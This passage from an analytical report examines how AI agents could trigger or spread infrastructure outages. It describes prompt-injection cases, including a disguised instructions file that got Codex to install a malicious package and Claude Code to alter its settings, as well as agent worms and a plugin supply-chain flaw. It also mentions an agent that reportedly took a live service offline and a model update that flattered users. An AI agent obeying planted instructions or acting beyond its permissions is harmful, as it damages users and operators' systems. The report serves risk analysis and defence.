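A smaller case that month did depend on a model. The security company Forever Security found a file of instructions, disguised as engineering guidelines, in a customer's Downloads folder. The file was meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, change its settings and install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the package from installing. When Forever's researchers recreated the attack in an isolated environment, Codex ran the malicious code in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote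 a similar file for Claude Code, which changed its settings as instructed in about half of the tests.

Both agents treat certain files in a trusted folder as instructions from the user. Forever argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch because the agents were working as designed. This makes the dispute over blame harder to settle, since the user may never have noticed the file and the agent had no clear sign that someone else had put it there.

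Competing agents can also share a flaw in the software around their models. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all had the same vulnerability. Each let developers lock an add-on to a particular version, but the add-on's owner could still replace that version with malicious code without the developer clicking on anything. Researchers found the vulnerability, and it was not known to have been used in an attack. Still, a company that kept a second supplier's agent as a backup could have had the same vulnerability in both, however different the models were.

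### What case reports can establish

A well-documented incident can prove that a route to damage exists. If the Financial Times' sources were right, the Cost Explorer outage showed that an agent with too much access could take down a live service. The Cline incident showed that a tampered release of a coding agent could reach developers. The evidence that prompt injection caused that compromise is weaker, because nobody has published a complete record of the attacker's steps.

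Incident counts can't show how often such failures happen unless somebody also counts the tasks in which nothing went wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collected 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. That would be one case in about 5,300 tasks if those agents had carried out a million tasks, or one in about 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion. An operator might reasonably accept the lower risk but refuse the higher one.

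Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* found that AI agent tools served as a delivery route in at least 14 of the 59 campaigns against software suppliers that the company tracked between June 2024 and June 2026. Those campaigns may not resemble the ones it missed. Phoenix warns that it had limited visibility before 2025, so some of the apparent growth could come from better monitoring. The 14 also include campaigns that used automatic settings, which don't depend on fooling an AI model.

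Some incidents are much easier to discover than others. The Cline incident and the package worms left traces on public sites that any researcher could examine. The Cost Explorer outage became widely known only because people inside Amazon spoke to a newspaper. A similar mistake might never become public at a company with no public code and no employees willing to talk about it, especially if an agent gave wrong answers without taking anything offline. Failed attacks are even harder to count. The file aimed at Codex is known because Forever's product blocked it and the company publicised the case.

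Publicity can also exaggerate AI's role. A 13-hour fault in a cost-tracking tool would probably have attracted little attention if an engineer had caused it by hand. Security companies gain customers when a threat looks new, and companies that sell agents benefit when the user gets the blame. Early reports can contain simple errors. Mallett's article described Cursor as an Anthropic product, which it wasn't, and the first reports of the tampered Claude Code extension listed only one of the two affected versions.

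Some of these biases make the number of known cases too high and others make it too low, so simply raising or lowering that number can't correct for them. Better estimates would require companies to record failures in a consistent way, along with how many tasks their agents performed and what the agents had permission to do. Britain's new reporting rules for financial firms could provide some of this data from March 2027, if firms also record whether an AI agent was involved.

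## Large outages and the disputed role of AI

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the US air traffic control network, JPMorgan Chase and the network of the National Security Agency (NSA). The US Homeland Security secretary suspected that AI had played a part, as did Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry. The Microsoft and air traffic outages have detailed explanations, and neither explanation involves an AI model going wrong.

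### Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 is a package of email, document and chat services. Most users had trouble reaching their email for nearly 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

The cause dated from July, when Microsoft updated the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's preliminary findings. Under heavy load, tasks inside a Windows process blocked one another while waiting for the same resource, until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

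The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, the chat service Teams had moved its traffic to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. The preliminary version instead attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, which took out nearly 14% of capacity. Losing 14% of a fleet puts about 16% more load on each remaining server, before any traffic arrives from Teams.

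When a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to servers that were still working, which had the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If all users had kept trying to connect, the remaining fifth would have faced five times their normal load. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that a Microsoft executive called this a "cascading failure". It was also a common-mode failure, because it could spread worldwide only if servers everywhere shared the defect. As in the earlier overload example, the outcome depended on spare capacity. Microsoft's servers had less than their operators believed, because the defect could stop a server at a load it should have handled.

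Recovery was slow partly because the faulty change was months old. Companies usually respond to a bad update by going back to the previous version, but Microsoft's normal tools couldn't quickly undo a change that old. Engineers had to find the defect and write a new update, then restart each affected server, install the update and restart the server again. Waiting traffic overwhelmed some servers as soon as they came back. Teams and the document service SharePoint partially recovered sooner because they moved their traffic to other gateways.

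During the outage, most users also couldn't open the main apps for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and most prompts failed or timed out. A security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery ran late as well, because it lacked up-to-date information about threats. An organisation that relied on Copilot would therefore have lost access to it because of a fault in ordinary software, however robust the AI model was.

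### The nationwide ground stop

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States from about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November until 8:15 p.m. It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

A flood of data had destabilised old equipment on the network that links radar sites, radio sites and control centres. According to FAA figures in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radar feeds and communications with aircraft at 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres. An ordinary modern web server could handle that rate of 200 to 250 attempts a second.

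About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the stop as a precaution. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) puts the total at nearly 20,000, perhaps because that count includes later days.

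NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports a more detailed account that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried and failed to install new equipment at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor tried again on 13 November. A fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the new router from being configured properly, but the technician didn't realise the line had a fault and forced the change through. That set off a chain of events on a backup copper line and flooded the network with signals.

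The sequence resembles the accidents Perrow described, because a faulty line and a forced configuration combined in a way the technician hadn't foreseen. The backup line also contributed to the problem. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function, which sends messages to many devices at once, on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones. It also stopped installing new routers.

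The companies and the FAA explain the outage differently. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made one of the devices L3Harris installed, says its device worked exactly as configured (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The FAA blamed the old network and said its modernisation programme was not at fault, although Bedford's own testimony begins with the installation of modern equipment.

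L3Harris and the administration both have a stake in the explanation. The company could lose work if its technician gets the blame, and the administration was asking Congress for about $50 billion to replace old systems. It had asked for $30 billion just days before the outage. *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has since acknowledged shortcomings in the oversight of contractors. *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an unnamed person who told The Washington Post that the inquiry had reached no final determination of the cause.

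### The dispute over AI

"AI caused the outage" could mean several things. An attacker might have used AI to break in, an AI tool might have written or installed a faulty change, or a model inside the system might have misread its input. Congressional sources suggested a less direct connection, in which operators had rushed to install patches, or software fixes, for flaws that AI had found. The published accounts bear on these possibilities in different ways:

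| Possible role for AI | Microsoft 365 | FAA ground stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers used AI | Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack | The FAA had no indication of a cyberattack |
| An AI tool made the faulty change | Microsoft denies it | The FAA says a technician forced the change through |
| A model misread its input | No model appears in Microsoft's explanation | No model appears in the FAA's or L3Harris's explanation |
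| Operators rushed a patch for a flaw that AI had found | The defect arrived in July, so rushed patches in November didn't introduce it | The accounts describe a planned equipment upgrade |

Microsoft's one-sentence denial was "This change was not caused by AI tooling," where "change" presumably means the July update. The question was reasonable because AI writes a substantial share of the company's code. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and so, like Amazon, has a reason to play down their role, and outsiders can't inspect the code's history. But its explanation is detailed and coherent without AI, and engineers were writing updates that failed under unusual loads long before they had coding assistants.

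The denial doesn't explain why Microsoft made the July update. If an AI tool had found a security flaw that prompted the update, AI would have contributed indirectly, even if people had written every line of the fix. Microsoft's explanation gives no sign of such a flaw. Haste also doesn't explain the outage well, because the change went through load tests and then ran for three months. The tests missed the problem because Microsoft ran them on the wrong machines, which can happen without time pressure.

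The indirect explanation has even less support for the ground stop. The technician was working on L3Harris's planned move from copper to fibre, which was already more than 70% complete, and there is no sign that he was installing a security patch. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cited sources who said that a network update had led to a reboot and a crash. Because "update" can describe a security patch or new hardware, early reports like this may have encouraged the comparison with rushed software fixes.

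There is much less evidence about the other two outages. JPMorgan Chase denied that AI had played a part in its outage. The denial is somewhat credible because a bank can check its records of recent changes, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. The NSA outage is harder to interpret, since an intelligence agency has good reasons not to describe its network. Neither outage is useful evidence for or against a role for AI unless someone can connect it to a particular change.

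Four large outages in six days could be a coincidence. If the United States has 30 outages of this size a year, at random times, the chance that at least four fall within some six-day period during the year is about 27%. The figure of 30 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the yearly number, which in turn depends on what counts as a large outage. At ten a year, the chance would be about 1%. People also notice clusters after they happen, and journalists look harder for outages once a few have made the news.

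The published accounts don't link the Microsoft and FAA outages. The FAA's ground stop began more than four hours after Microsoft's service had recovered, and the two explanations have no component in common. Both outages began with a change to a working system, as many outages do.

### How finding flaws faster could cause outages

The congressional sources' explanation is plausible in general, even though the evidence doesn't support it for Microsoft or the FAA. It would work in five steps:

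1. AI tools find flaws in software faster than people did.
2. Software makers release more patches. Attackers can study a patch to learn about the flaw it fixes, so customers have a reason to install it quickly.
3. Operators with the same number of staff have less time to test each patch, or install more of them together.
4. A patch conflicts with an old system that nobody had tested it on, and the system fails.
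5. Other systems that depend on the old one fail too, or take on its work and become overloaded.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft also attributes the volume to language models.

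These figures don't show how many more changes a typical operator makes. Microsoft packages many fixes into one update, so a customer might install a few large updates in October rather than 1,400 small ones. Many of the recorded flaws are in software that a given operator doesn't use. The number of changes could therefore have grown much more slowly than the number of flaws, although each update may now alter more of the system.

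Simple arithmetic shows why the third and fourth steps matter. If each update has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, an operator who installs 500 a year has a 39% chance of at least one outage. At 1,000 updates a year, the chance is 63%. These figures assume that the risk per update stays the same, but it could rise if each update gets less testing. If a team has 40 hours a week for testing, doubling the number of updates from ten to 20 cuts the time for each from four hours to two.

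Installing updates together can also cause failures, because two updates that work separately may conflict. Five updates form 10 pairs and ten form 45, so doubling the size of a batch more than quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict. When a large batch causes a failure, engineers have more changes to check before they know which one to undo.

Old systems make these problems worse. An air traffic network or a bank's central ledger may run on equipment that the supplier no longer supports, and staff may have no full copy on which to test a change. Bedford told Congress that some FAA facilities still use floppy disks and that workers sometimes 3D-print replacement parts. A fault can surprise even the people who run such a network when they install a security patch or, as in El Dorado, a new router.

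None of this would be a robustness failure, because the AI tool that found the flaw would have been right about it. Training models to resist prompt injection would not prevent the outage. Kiro's part in the Cost Explorer outage was different because the agent's own action reportedly took the service down.

A few companies' models can find flaws in programs that millions of organisations use, and those organisations then have to change their systems in the same few weeks. Outages caused by these rushed changes would still be a systemic effect of AI. The organisations' systems could fail around the same time even if they had little software in common, because their staff would all have little time for testing. Buying models from several suppliers wouldn't help, since any supplier's model could find the flaw.

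Delaying patches to test them is also risky, because attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady. At that rate, they would exploit about 1,400 out of 100,000 flaws. An operator who could identify those in advance could install their fixes immediately and test the rest properly. In practice, operators have to guess, and a wrong guess could let in an attacker who causes a longer outage than a bad patch would. AI could also shorten testing. It is therefore uncertain whether faster flaw-finding leads to more outages overall.

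Better evidence would come from operators' records of the changes they made before each failure. An outage would support the theory only if the records showed that a security patch caused it, that an AI tool had found the flaw the patch fixed, and that the operator had cut testing short to install the patch. An increase in both flaws and outages in the same year wouldn't be enough.

### How far one ordinary fault can travel

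Three earlier events show how much disruption can follow from a single fault without AI causing it. In each of them, services took far longer to recover than the original fault lasted:

| Event | Scale | Original fault lasted | Recovery took |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of machines |
| AWS outage, October 2025 | More than 17 million outage reports from users | Just under three hours | About 15 hours |
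| Virginia data centres, July 2024 | About 1,500 megawatts of electricity demand | 82 seconds | Hours |

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file to help the software recognise new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the file required the software to check a 21st piece of data, but the software had supplied only 20. The software tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st item, so tests hadn't exposed the mismatch, and an automatic checker wrongly approved the new file.

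CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. This was a common-mode failure, since the same file crashed each computer and the crash didn't spread between them. Secondary failures followed in the organisations that used the computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews couldn't keep up with the changes.

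The incident also shows that updating quickly for security can cause harm. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of CrowdStrike's software, but that setting didn't apply to this kind of file, which the company sent to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1% of Windows computers, but the disruption was large because a disproportionate share of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations that many people rely on.

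The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. It spread because those services depended on the database, not because they shared a defect. According to Amazon, two copies of an automatic program were updating the database's internet address records. One ran slowly and replaced a new set of records with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers restored the records by hand.

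The outage continued after engineers restored the database. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It then tried to reconnect to so many at once that requests timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Banking services, games, messaging apps and government websites failed in several countries.

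A year earlier, a fault had spread from the grid to data centres and back. On 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia from lightning failed. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, causing six brief dips in voltage, according to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the grid regulator. Data centres in the area had backup systems that counted these dips. After three dips within a minute, a typical system switched its data centre to backup power until somebody reconnected it to the grid by hand.

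About 60 data centres disconnected from the grid at almost the same time, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand. The sudden loss disturbed the grid much as losing a large power station would, but in the opposite direction. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that was holding the voltage up. There was no wider blackout, but NERC warned that larger losses could become a serious danger as data centres grow.

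Each data centre had protected its own computers sensibly, and the backup systems worked as designed. But many of the data centres used a similar rule and faced the same voltage dips, so they disconnected together, much as Waymo's cars all paused at dark traffic lights. Reconnecting them also required coordination, because 1,500 megawatts of demand returning at once would have disturbed the grid again.

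## Which scenarios are plausible

No public account attributes any of the large outages above to an AI model that misread its input. Scenario analysis assesses whether one could start that way by breaking a hypothetical sequence of events into steps and examining the evidence for each.

The links in the five scenarios below fall into three groups. Some have been observed in working systems. Researchers have shown others in experiments, including simulations. The rest are conjectured, supported mostly by reasoning. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one link doesn't automatically support the whole scenario. Even if every link has happened somewhere, the links may never have happened in sequence.

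The tampered update scenario has the most steps that have been observed. The two grid scenarios are the least certain, mainly because it is unclear how many operators let AI act without approval.

### How likely a chain is

A scenario that requires several events can't be more likely than the least likely of them. If one of five events has a 2% chance, the scenario has at most a 2% chance, however well documented the other four are. Its probability may be much lower than that, depending on whether the events are independent.

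Suppose harm requires five safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten.

A partly shared cause can bring the result much closer to the second figure. Suppose that 5% of the time something, such as a stolen administrator's password, weakens all five safeguards at once, and each then fails with a probability of 90%. To keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at 10%, each must fail about 5.8% of the time otherwise. The chance that all five fail is then about 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or 3%, which is roughly 3,000 times the figure for independent safeguards. Tests of each safeguard alone would show the same 10% failure rate whether or not the safeguards shared a cause of failure.

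A detailed scenario can also make an outcome look less likely than it is, because there may be many other ways to reach that outcome. If ten independent chains of events each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.6%. Rejecting one detailed scenario therefore doesn't rule out the kind of harm it describes.

### A tampered update that spreads through coding agents

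In this scenario, an attacker tampers with a popular coding tool, and the change spreads from developers' computers into the software that essential services run.

| Link | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker publishes a tampered release | Observed | Cline's command-line program, February 2026 |
| Computers install it automatically | Observed | The tampered Claude Code extension, which affected at most 5,000 Cursor users |
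| It steals credentials and adds itself to other projects | Observed | The Miasma worm |
| Coding agents follow its instructions and pass it on | Shown in experiments | AgentWorm, which succeeded in 63% of trials |
| The infected software stops an essential service | Observed without AI, conjectured for coding agents | NotPetya, 2017 |

The NotPetya cyberattack began with a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software. According to the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, it caused more than $10 billion in damage and a week-long shutdown at Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. No AI was involved, but the attack shows how far damage from a bad update can spread beyond the original product.

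The chain might not need the fourth link, since Miasma spread without coding agents having to pass it on. That makes the scenario more likely, but also means more robust models would do less to prevent it.

Several barriers could stop the attack early. A sandbox blocked AgentWorm completely in tests, an approval step can stop an agent from installing a package, and credentials that expire quickly limit what a thief can do with them. Later in the attack, separate networks should keep an infected office computer away from industrial controllers. But controllers also need software updates, so a supplier that unknowingly shipped infected code could still infect them.

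### A shared model that fails or changes

A model that many operators use could go offline, or it could keep running and give wrong answers. These two failures would spread differently:

| Link | The model goes offline | The model gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The fault reaches many customers at once | Observed when the Microsoft 365 outage cut off Copilot | Observed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users |
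| Customers don't respond in time | Conjectured, for lack of a working substitute | Conjectured, because ordinary monitoring shows nothing wrong |
| The trouble reaches other suppliers | Conjectured for AI models, observed on Microsoft's email servers | Not needed, since customers keep using the model |
| Essential services stop or make harmful decisions | Conjectured | Conjectured |

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells information and software to banks, which found that 72% of US banks had no kill switch or failure-reporting procedure for AI models. This suggests that many banks would be slow to respond when a model fails. The harm would depend on what they use the models for, which the figure doesn't show. A bank can wait for a document-summarising tool to be fixed, but if it loses its fraud checks, it may have to choose between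 blocking legitimate payments and approving fraudulent ones.

The collapse of Southwest Airlines' crew-scheduling system in December 2022 is a useful comparison, although it didn't involve a shared AI model. The system was down for several days and the airline cancelled over 15,000 flights, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*. The airline still had its aircraft and crews but had lost its means of matching them.

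Developers can limit how far a bad update spreads by releasing it in stages. Recovery could also be faster than after the CrowdStrike crash, when staff had to repair many computers by hand, because a developer can restore an earlier version of a hosted model on its own servers. Customers would still have to find and correct the decisions they made with the faulty version.

A contract with a rival supplier that has spare capacity would help during an outage. It would help less when a model gives wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Switching to manual operation protects against both failures if enough trained people remain.

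### Computing agents that act together

Suppose that agents in many data centres read the same false warning of a dangerous software flaw and shut down servers to contain it. The data centres' demand for electricity would drop suddenly, which could disturb the grid. This would take five steps:

1. Cloud companies let agents stop or move jobs without approval. This has been observed at least once, if the reports about Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage are right, but nobody has published how common it is.
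2. The same false warning reaches agents at many sites. This is conjectured.
3. The agents respond in the same way. Experiments support this, since some attacks work on several companies' models, and Waymo's cars all hesitated at dark traffic lights.
4. Electricity demand changes sharply at many sites. This was observed without AI in Virginia in July 2024, when about 60 data centres dropped 1,500 megawatts.
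5. The grid can't absorb the change, and failures spread. This is conjectured. Virginia had no wider blackout.

Stopping jobs would probably disturb the grid less than the Virginia event did. Those data centres disconnected almost at once, whereas agents would take time to shut down work, and idle servers still use power. The Virginia sites dropped an average of 25 megawatts each. If stopping jobs cut demand by half as much per site, about 120 data centres would have to stop jobs to remove the same 1,500 megawatts.

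Operators could also have each site wait a random time of up to an hour before acting. Demand would then fall by 1,500 megawatts at an average of 25 megawatts a minute, which would give grid operators time to adjust other supplies. The same delay would help when the jobs restarted. However, a delay is a bad idea if the warning is real and an attacker is already inside. Requiring approval for any action that affects more than a set share of servers would avoid that trade-off only if somebody was always available to decide quickly.

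The remaining barriers are spare capacity on the grid and limits that a separate local system enforces, like the ones Google placed around its cooling model. Neither depends on the agent recognising that the warning is false.

### Grid assistants misled by false measurements

An assistant in a grid control room could recommend a harmful action because its data is wrong. The experiments cover the middle of this chain better than its ends:

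| Link | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False measurements reach the operator | Shown to be possible | Researchers found 46 vulnerabilities in three vendors' solar products |
| The assistant's safety check accepts them | Shown in experiments | A conventional check approved 95% of unsafe requests in Xia's simulation |
| The assistant acts alone, or a person approves the action | Conjectured | Prototypes of control-room agents exist |
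| The action overloads a line or pushes voltage outside its limits | Shown in experiments | Simulations by Rafy and Xia |
| Lines disconnect one after another | Observed without AI | The North American blackout of August 2003 |

The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people, so the last link is possible. But a cascade on that scale needs a grid already under strain, and Xia tested a single local network. The language models in Xia's tests also did far better than the conventional check.

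Slow adoption may be the main reason to doubt the third link. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI takes decades to spread through safety-critical work because nobody can test a complex model under every condition in which it will be used. It cites a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. AI has advanced quickly since then, but a utility that has to prove to a regulator that an assistant is safe may not adopt it much faster than before.

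An attacker would also need a long time to prepare. According to BlueDot Impact, preparation took more than six months for a 30-minute attack on Ukraine's grid, and two years for the Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers. It argues that AI could shorten this preparation, which would leave defenders less time to notice an intruder.

Independent meters were the best barrier in the experiments, at least until the attacker adapted. Separate networks, protective relays and crews who can operate substations by hand, as Ukraine's did in 2015, would limit the consequences. Damaged equipment would take longer to repair or replace, and BlueDot Impact suggests that replacing an overloaded generator could take weeks.

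### Trading agents and the flash crash

Financial markets provide the clearest precedent for automated systems causing trouble together. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

The 2010 flash crash had no single cause, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders, and buyers were becoming scarce. One institution then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion.

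The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains why that sale did so much damage. The algorithm sold at a rate based on trading volume, without regard to price or time. Fast traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same institution had taken more than five hours. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the fall from futures to shares.

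A five-second pause in futures trading helped end the slide. Exchanges later cancelled trades in 286 securities that had been made at prices 60% away from their earlier level, according to the SEC. Markets can undo some failures this way, but power grids can't.

AI trading agents could repeat the pattern with a different trigger. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gave three language models a position in one stock and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

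The paper then simulates a market with hundreds of agents that decide as those models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Another test, without fake news, used agents whose model tended to sell when prices fell. Adding 400 of these agents to a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%.

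The trading pause that US exchanges now apply to large shares never started in 300 runs with fake headlines. Two measures together did work: an automatic freeze on orders, which took effect without waiting for a model's answer, and fixed loss limits outside the model. None of the 15 academic designs the paper reviewed describes such a freeze, and none of the seven with public code enforces such limits. Commercial trading firms may well have both.

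*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a simulation with the opposite result. It mixed language-model traders with others that traded at random. The larger the models' share of the market, the closer prices stayed to the asset's fair value, and this held for all three model families tested. These agents could accurately judge how far the price was from fair value, whereas the agents in the crash simulation had just read something false. Whether acting alike helps or does harm seems to depend on whether the shared information is right.

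Applied to real markets, the chain looks like this:

| Link | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many trading agents rely on similar models and news | Observed in part | The broker Robinhood reported over 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, but not how many share a model |
| They react to a false report in the same way | Shown in experiments | All three models sold everything |
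| Their orders crash the price before a pause stops them | Shown in experiments, and observed with older algorithms | The 400-agent simulation, and the 2010 crash |
| Losses disrupt banks or payments | Conjectured | The 2010 crash mostly reversed within minutes |

A group of AI agents may hold far fewer independent opinions than it has members. One study cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If the study used the standard formula for effective sample size, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between any two forecasters. But the Federal Reserve experiments mentioned earlier found that language models followed the crowd less often than people do.

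*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey from May, noted a lack of studies on the combined effect of many agents on a market. The crash simulation has since filled part of that gap, but evidence from live markets is still missing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. Any estimate of how often 400 agents would hold the same stock, or how much of its trading they would make up, is therefore a guess.

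### Gartner's forecast and its critics

In February 2026, the research and advisory company Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028 (Gartner, 2026). Its analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause might be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point. For example, a model that balances a power grid could misclassify ordinary demand as instability and cut power to whole regions.

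The mechanism is plausible, since ordinary automation disconnected the Virginia data centres in response to a few brief voltage dips. But Gartner's example assumes that power networks already rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. Most of the grid uses of AI that ARI describes are less directly involved in controlling the grid.

The announcement also gives no probability or method, and it doesn't define how much infrastructure must fail or for how long. The probability depends heavily on both, since an hour-long outage of one regional payment service is quite likely in some G20 country, whatever the cause, while the loss of a national grid is rare.

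The forecast is also more likely to come true because a shutdown in any one of the G20's 19 individual countries would fulfil it. It covered about two years. If each country had a 1% chance of such a shutdown each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 32%. To be 90% confident, Gartner would have to assume a yearly chance of about 6% per country, which is a strong claim about something with no clear precedent.

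Critics quoted by CybersecAsia, a trade publication, object that a press release isn't a study and that security vendors tend to amplify such predictions. They see more danger in how companies manage automated systems than in AI itself. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, warned that one misconfiguration could cascade through poorly controlled machine accounts, which programs use to log in to one another. His company sells software for managing logins, so he also has a commercial interest in such warnings.

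This criticism weakens Gartner's forecast less than it seems to, because both could be right. For example, a grid model might cut off a region because someone had given it too much authority. The Cost Explorer dispute was similar, in that Amazon blamed the permissions and others blamed the agent.

Gartner's main recommendation is an override that only authorised operators can use. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why an off switch may not be enough. Stopping one component doesn't necessarily stop a process that runs across several organisations, and it doesn't reverse what other systems have already done with its output. An operator may also hesitate to switch off something an essential service needs. How well an override works therefore depends on the manual or conventional controls that take over.

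Former security officials disagree about how bad a deliberate attack might be. An Axios reporter asked seven officials and experts to describe a major cyberattack that used AI (*The Big One*, 2026). Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called an attack of unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps within one to five years. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected a strike on a few targets or one industry, because an attacker gains little by using its best weapons on everything. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, raised the possibility of an accident in which a state that has already broken into food or water systems loses control of its AI agent. These are informed opinions, but the question encouraged worst-case answers.

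Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous cyberweapons create a credible path to catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety suggests that major attacks on infrastructure are uncommon mainly because capable attackers hold back, not because the systems are secure. If so, the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence of what would happen in a war, or if an AI agent acted without its owner's restraint. BlueDot Impact attributes the rarity to the difficulty of such attacks. Both explanations are probably partly true, and AI would change the difficulty of attacks more directly than it would change attackers' restraint.

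### How far an outage is from a catastrophe

The precedents in this section lasted from minutes to a week, and all the affected systems recovered. The flash crash was over in minutes, and Ukraine's grid was back within hours. A US fuel pipeline stayed shut for several days after a ransomware attack in 2021, and Maersk was halted for a week.

Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the word "existential" for three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of people's ability to influence their future. A civilisation-wide catastrophe doesn't count unless it leads to one of these. Failure to recover by a particular date isn't enough, since people might still recover later.

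Their accounting separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

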